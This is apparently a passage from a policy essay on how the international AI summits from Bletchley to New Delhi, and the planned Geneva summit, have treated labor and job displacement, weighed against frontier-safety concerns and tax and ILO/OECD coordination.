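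Speakers from Microsoft, the Indian IT company Infosys and the online recruitment firm Info Edge urged people to focus on learning rather than fear layoffs. They conceded that AI would displace some roles but expected it to create as many opportunities, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Training also benefits the companies that offer it, because people who learn to use their products may become customers. None of these offers included a promise to consult staff, which employers had at least made in writing in Paris.

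### The New Delhi commitments

The companies made their main joint promise on labor in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister announced on 19 February. The first of the two commitments concerns evidence on how people use AI, and the second concerns testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings.

The Asia Group lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere among the participants, along with four Indian developers. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* has a shorter list. Neither list includes Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese company, although xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu had both joined the safety commitments at Seoul.

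Under the first commitment, companies have until the next summit to publish anonymized, aggregated findings about how their systems are used. The Indian ministry said this is meant to support policymaking on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima process.

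Such data could be valuable, particularly for countries that now have to rely on American studies, but it cannot show job losses by itself. For example, OpenAI might find that accountants in Kenya were using ChatGPT for twice as much bookkeeping as a year before, but it would not know whether their firms had stopped hiring trainees. To find out, a government would have to compare the company's figures with its own employment statistics, which some countries do not collect in enough detail. Companies can also choose what to publish, and the public descriptions of the commitment do not include a common format or an outside check.

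Anthropic was already doing much of this. In the week of the Paris summit, it released its Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people do with Claude and whether the model helps with a task or takes it over. The commitment may require more change from companies that had published less. No company appears to have issued a report specifically to fulfill it yet, but they have until June 2027.

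Experts on AI risk had mixed reactions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors, but that neither topic had reached the official outcome. So frontier-safety advocates and labor campaigners both felt that the summit had neglected their subject.

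### The four summits compared

In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, Singh describes how the summits moved from existential risk at Bletchley toward the spread of AI and its use for development in New Delhi. Labor did not gain steadily from this broader agenda, as governments agreed on less about work in New Delhi than they had in Paris a year earlier.

| Summit | What the main texts contain on work | Did the US and UK endorse the governments' text? | Follow-up on work |
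|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Employment appears once, among areas where AI is in use and poses risks. | Both did. | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | The companies' commitments covered severe risks from frontier AI, not labor. | Both did. | None |
| Paris, 2025 | Governments wanted AI to shape work and labor markets positively and to foster social dialogue. | Neither did. | Observatory network; separate voluntary pledge by employers |
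| New Delhi, 2026 | Governments supported skills, AI literacy and training. | Both did. | Voluntary reskilling principles and workforce playbook; companies to publish data on AI use by the next summit |

The US and UK rejected the text with the most on labor, but probably for reasons that had little to do with labor.

### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland has not made work a theme of the next summit. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in August, the Swiss communications office BAKOM announced two priorities under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust": using AI for "prosperity and progress for all", and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Either could include labor, but the office did not mention jobs or workers. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti also did not mention jobs in his July remarks on the country's aims, as reported in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*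 (2026). He stressed the participation of developing countries and practical governance.

The Swiss government had heard arguments for putting work on the summit's agenda. In April 2026 it received GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's consultation report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), which drew on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. Roundtable participants thought the future of work and labor disruption were important but "still relatively immature" as policy areas. Several written submissions proposed making changes to work in law, finance, consulting and similar professions a primary theme, because Switzerland's economy depends on these professions. The contributors were not a representative sample, and more of them were interested in the two subjects the organizers identified as leading, which were open AI infrastructure, and security and human rights.

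Unions still have time to influence the program. Before the summit, Switzerland is running events and consultations called Road to Geneva, open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. One official event, in November 2026, was about how Switzerland could depend less on American and Chinese AI, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026). A union federation could propose one on work, perhaps with the ILO, which is based in Geneva. Swiss officials have also said their two priorities leave room for new developments in AI.

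## Are AI summits the right place to deal with labor?

Some frontier-safety advocates fear that a summit with labor on its agenda will neglect catastrophic risk. Other skeptics think governments can handle job losses at home, or that the ILO and the OECD are better equipped for anything that needs international cooperation. These objections are independent, since another forum could be a better place to discuss labor even if doing so at a summit wouldn't harm the safety agenda.

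### The crowding-out argument

Many safety experts were angry about the Paris summit. Stuart Russell called the draft statement's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Yoshua Bengio said world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and "the summit missed this opportunity", as Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious, according to CSIS.

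These critics objected to what governments had left out and did not blame the sessions on work. The case against a broad agenda comes from policy researchers. Before the Paris summit, the researcher Lucia Velasco argued that leaders and executives already had too many AI events to attend, including the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum. At a summit with five themes, including the future of work, they would either spread their attention thinly or neglect some themes. Velasco added in *The AI Summit Series* that no other major forum focused on the most capable AI systems. On this view, other forums can deal with labor if a summit leaves it out, but they can't do the same for catastrophic risk.

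Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, drew a similar conclusion after Paris. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he wrote that trying to combine extreme risks with AI acceleration, inclusion and social harms at the next summit "would be a mistake". He expected this to increase tension between the people who cared about each subject and to produce weak results on all of them. He also thought the US would more readily support narrow cooperation on security than broad regulation.

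Work on labor doesn't always take much of leaders' scarce time. The French labor ministry's conference in 2025 mostly involved labor officials, unions and employers, few of whom would otherwise have been negotiating about loss of control. Labor competes more directly with other topics for space in the declaration and time in the leaders' own sessions.

Other forums are now somewhat less scarce. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings (2026). But that meeting covers AI governance in general, and in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still saw a need for sustained work on frontier AI at the summits.

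### What weakened the safety work?

New Delhi provides a rough test of whether worker protection had been crowding out safety. If it had, safety should have recovered there, because worker protection had disappeared from the governments' declaration by then. But the text on safety was also thin. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organizers, as saying beforehand that the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but also that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park".

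The test is imperfect because the New Delhi summit was still very broad, and only one of its working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer he was worried about "a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He may be right that a broad agenda has this effect, but worker protection can't have caused it in New Delhi because the summit largely ignored the subject.

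A broader agenda doesn't always prevent progress on safety. The hosts at Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the program, and companies still made their main safety commitments there. Several published or updated their safety policies before Paris, as they had promised. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford praised Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in particular, but noted that the French developer Mistral had not produced the policy it had promised.

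The hosts' priorities explain more of the decline. President Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the summit's chief organizer, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Transformer blamed the promotion of French companies for the weak result. In a commentary, Brookings described the New Delhi summit as a further move from governance and safety toward innovation and national AI champions.

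American policy probably contributed as well. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in *The Times* that the US had insisted that the Paris statement omit existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the UN. The final statement did cover the environment, so the US did not get everything it reportedly wanted. He also observed that discussion of present harms was "notably muted" in Paris. If so, labor and safety both lost attention to investment, and excluding one would have done little to help the other.

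Some safety advocates want both labor and safety discussed. Wildeford criticized Vance for not explaining how he would keep his promise that AI would not replace people, and wrote that "we need actual plans for how to empower workers in the AI age". In the same passage, he asked for tests and response plans for AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had similar concerns about both subjects. The 2025 and 2026 editions of the scientific report that Bengio leads both include effects on labor markets among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

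A government can discuss jobs at a summit without dismissing the risks that dominated the first two summits. A commentary in Tech Policy Press that welcomed the change in Paris did call those risks "far-fetched," and it regretted that the US and UK had not helped to marginalize them by signing the summit's declaration.

### How much is AI affecting employment?

The best-known evidence concerns young Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement across the economy. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

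The 19 percent figure is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less-exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89, and part of the gap would come from growth elsewhere. Employers can also create such a gap just by hiring fewer graduates. The cause is also disputed. When the first version of the study appeared, Google economists blamed interest rates for the pattern, according to Fortune (2026).

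The ILO has also reported emerging evidence that employers hire fewer people for entry-level jobs as they adopt generative AI. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC, 2026), which represents unions at the OECD, cited this evidence in a statement to OECD ministers.

French companies expect AI to have a larger effect on jobs later. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, described by Genre and Parpais, firms predicted a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that empirical studies could not yet determine AI's total effect, partly because firms were still making only modest use of it.

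Governments therefore have good reason to watch entry-level hiring. But a problem that occurs in many countries doesn't necessarily require an international agreement. If graduates in Lyon and Chicago both struggle to find work, the French and American governments can each respond independently. Coordination needs a further justification, such as one country's policy making another country's problem worse.

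### The economic case for coordination

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) describes how a firm in a rich country, once it has paid to develop a labor-saving technology, can often introduce it around the world fairly cheaply. Poorer countries may then lose the low labor costs that made their exports competitive, while much of the profit goes to companies in rich countries. For example, if an American chatbot replaced call-center staff in Manila, the Philippines would lose the wages and might be unable to tax the profits from the chatbot to support the workers who lost their jobs.

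*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies the point to far more powerful AI. It models a country where foreigners own a share of the AI in use and receive the same share of the income from it. If foreigners owned 75 percent, residents would receive a quarter of that income before tax. Inequality within the country could fall, because the people who gain most would live abroad, but the country would be poorer.

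Their longest-run scenario assumes AI that can do every essential task in the economy without people, which goes far beyond anything in the payroll data. They argue that the most effective way to reduce inequality in that case would be to spread the ownership of capital or tax the income from it, including income from computing hardware and robots. Capital taxes would often need international cooperation because capital moves across borders much more easily than workers do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies can also move data centers, intellectual property or just their reported profits to places with lower taxes.

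An example shows why governments might want an agreement. Suppose countries A and B each have AI profits of 100 and tax them at 20 percent. A then cuts its rate to 15 percent, which draws 60 of B's profits to A.

| Tax rates | A raises | B raises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 20% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A at 15%, B at 20% | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Both at 15%, with no profits moving | 15 | 15 | 30 |

A gains from the cut at first because it taxes 160 instead of 100. B can then raise 15 instead of 8 by matching A's rate. Each then has 5 less than at the start to spend on things like retraining and unemployment benefits, and neither can return to 20 percent alone without losing profits to the other. An agreement to keep the rate at 20 percent would avoid this.

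The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much profit moves. A would gain from its tax cut only if it attracted more than about 33 of B's profits. If companies mostly stayed where their customers and engineers were, tax competition would be a smaller problem.

Governments have already negotiated a minimum corporate tax through the OECD. The rate is 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million, so it would not stop the cut in the example but would discourage deeper ones. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, which argues for a higher rate, reports that the minimum is going ahead without applying to American multinationals. It also reports that a separate plan to let countries tax more of the profits made from their residents has stalled, mainly because of American objections. Moving the negotiations to an AI summit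 would not solve these problems, because the same US government would take part and fewer tax officials would be there to help.

Some taxes also need less coordination. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend that governments turn first to consumption taxes if AI reduces labor income. A government can collect these where customers live, so a company can't avoid them just by moving its data center. But consumption taxes generally take a larger share of income from poorer people, as Growiec and colleagues note. They would also do little for a country whose residents had lost their export jobs and were spending less.

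Labor standards raise a similar question. TUAC argues in its statement that free movement of capital has let companies produce wherever costs are lowest and has fueled "a race to the bottom in labour costs". If a government made employers negotiate before automating call-center work with AI, its country might lose the remaining jobs to one without such a rule. The risk is lower for the postal workers who complained about scheduling software. France could regulate that software alone, because La Poste can't deliver letters in Lyon from another country.

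### What governments can do at home

Most help for displaced workers depends on national institutions. Governments pay unemployment benefits through very different systems and write labor laws to fit different courts, unions and employment contracts. A summit of 90 governments could agree that workers deserve support, but it could not sensibly decide how many weeks of benefits a laid-off programmer should get in both Canada and Kenya.

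Governments have also acted without waiting for the summits. The G7 Employment Working Group's *Compendium of best practices*, which the ILO and OECD prepared in 2025, describes a Canadian program that retrains people after mass layoffs and Japanese benefits that cover part of the cost of AI courses. Britain uses its existing equality law against discriminatory AI hiring. The EU's AI Act shows that some coordination is possible below the global level. It treats AI systems for hiring and managing workers as high-risk and requires transparency and oversight.

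The argument for leaving job losses to national governments is less convincing for poorer countries. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that these countries tend to have weaker social protection and more trouble collecting taxes. To pay for expanded unemployment insurance, such a government may need money from abroad or a larger share of the tax on multinational profits, and both require other governments' cooperation. None of the summits has offered either as a response to job losses.

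### The ILO, the OECD and the G7

Unions have a much more secure position at the ILO than at a summit, where they depend on the host for an invitation. Each country's delegation to the ILO's annual conference includes worker and employer representatives, who vote alongside governments, including on new conventions.

Unions have a formal advisory role at the OECD, through TUAC, but no vote. TUAC submitted its statement to the ministerial meeting on 3 and 4 June 2026 as an official meeting document. It called for laws making employers "inform, consult and negotiate with workers and their unions" about AI, and for support for people who lose their jobs. It also warned that the ILO, where unions have a stronger formal role, was "under direct political attack", so such a role doesn't guarantee that governments will listen.

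The OECD's general recommendation on AI already goes further on labor than the summit declarations. In the text, which UNI Global Union quotes, the OECD asks governments to make the transition fair for workers through social dialogue and other means, and mentions training and support for people whose jobs disappear. Like a summit declaration, the recommendation is not legally binding.

The OECD also planned a separate recommendation for 2025 on AI in the labor market. It is unclear whether governments adopted it, and TUAC's 2026 statement does not mention it. The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* reviews policies in the G7, the EU and some Latin American countries.

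The G7 countries agreed on an action plan for AI at work in 2024. It covers six areas:

- skills
- automation, productivity and fairness
- privacy and discrimination
- health, safety and workers' autonomy
- transparency and accountability
- social dialogue

The plan is broader than anything governments have agreed at an AI summit, and the G7 asked the ILO and OECD to report on each country's progress. But the plan lists measures that governments "can use" and requires none of them. The G7 Employment Working Group relied on governments' answers to a questionnaire, which show what policies exist but not how well they work.

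The G7 labor ministers' meeting in June 2026 shows the limits of giving unions better access. The ministers met leaders of international union and employer groups at the ILO's headquarters, but their promises on AI were about training, and in their communiqué they wanted to "expand the use of AI in the workplaces". They mentioned job displacement in a passage on unfair foreign competition, not AI. The New Delhi summit had produced much the same emphasis on skills, though unions had far less access there.

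### What summits can add

The summits' main advantage is that AI companies attend. Velasco argued that the companies' Seoul safety commitments could not have come out of a meeting centered on governments, such as the G7 or G20. The same argument applies to the New Delhi promise to publish data on AI use. Abhishek Singh wanted governments to have such data so that they could "align their approach towards skilling and reskilling". Labor ministers can study employment without the companies, but they need the companies' data to see what people ask Claude or ChatGPT to do.

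The summits also bring together heads of government from countries that don't all belong to the OECD or G7. India and China belong to neither, although both belong to the ILO. A head of government can commit money or order several ministries to work together, which a labor minister usually can't do alone. So far, leaders have not used the summits to do either for workers.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed two tracks to protect the safety agenda without dropping everything else. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI and include the leading AI countries and companies. The second would cover AI in the public interest and AI's wider effects on society, and would include more countries. They questioned whether every subject on the Paris program, which included the future of work, needed coordinated action at this level.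 They recommended that any political declaration concentrate on the first track.

Labor would probably end up in the second track. That would give unions a regular place to raise it, but it could also separate them from the AI companies, whose presence is one of the best reasons to discuss labor at a summit. A joint session on job losses caused by the most capable models would reduce this problem and fit the first track's focus on advanced AI. Complaints about ordinary scheduling software could go to the ILO or national governments.
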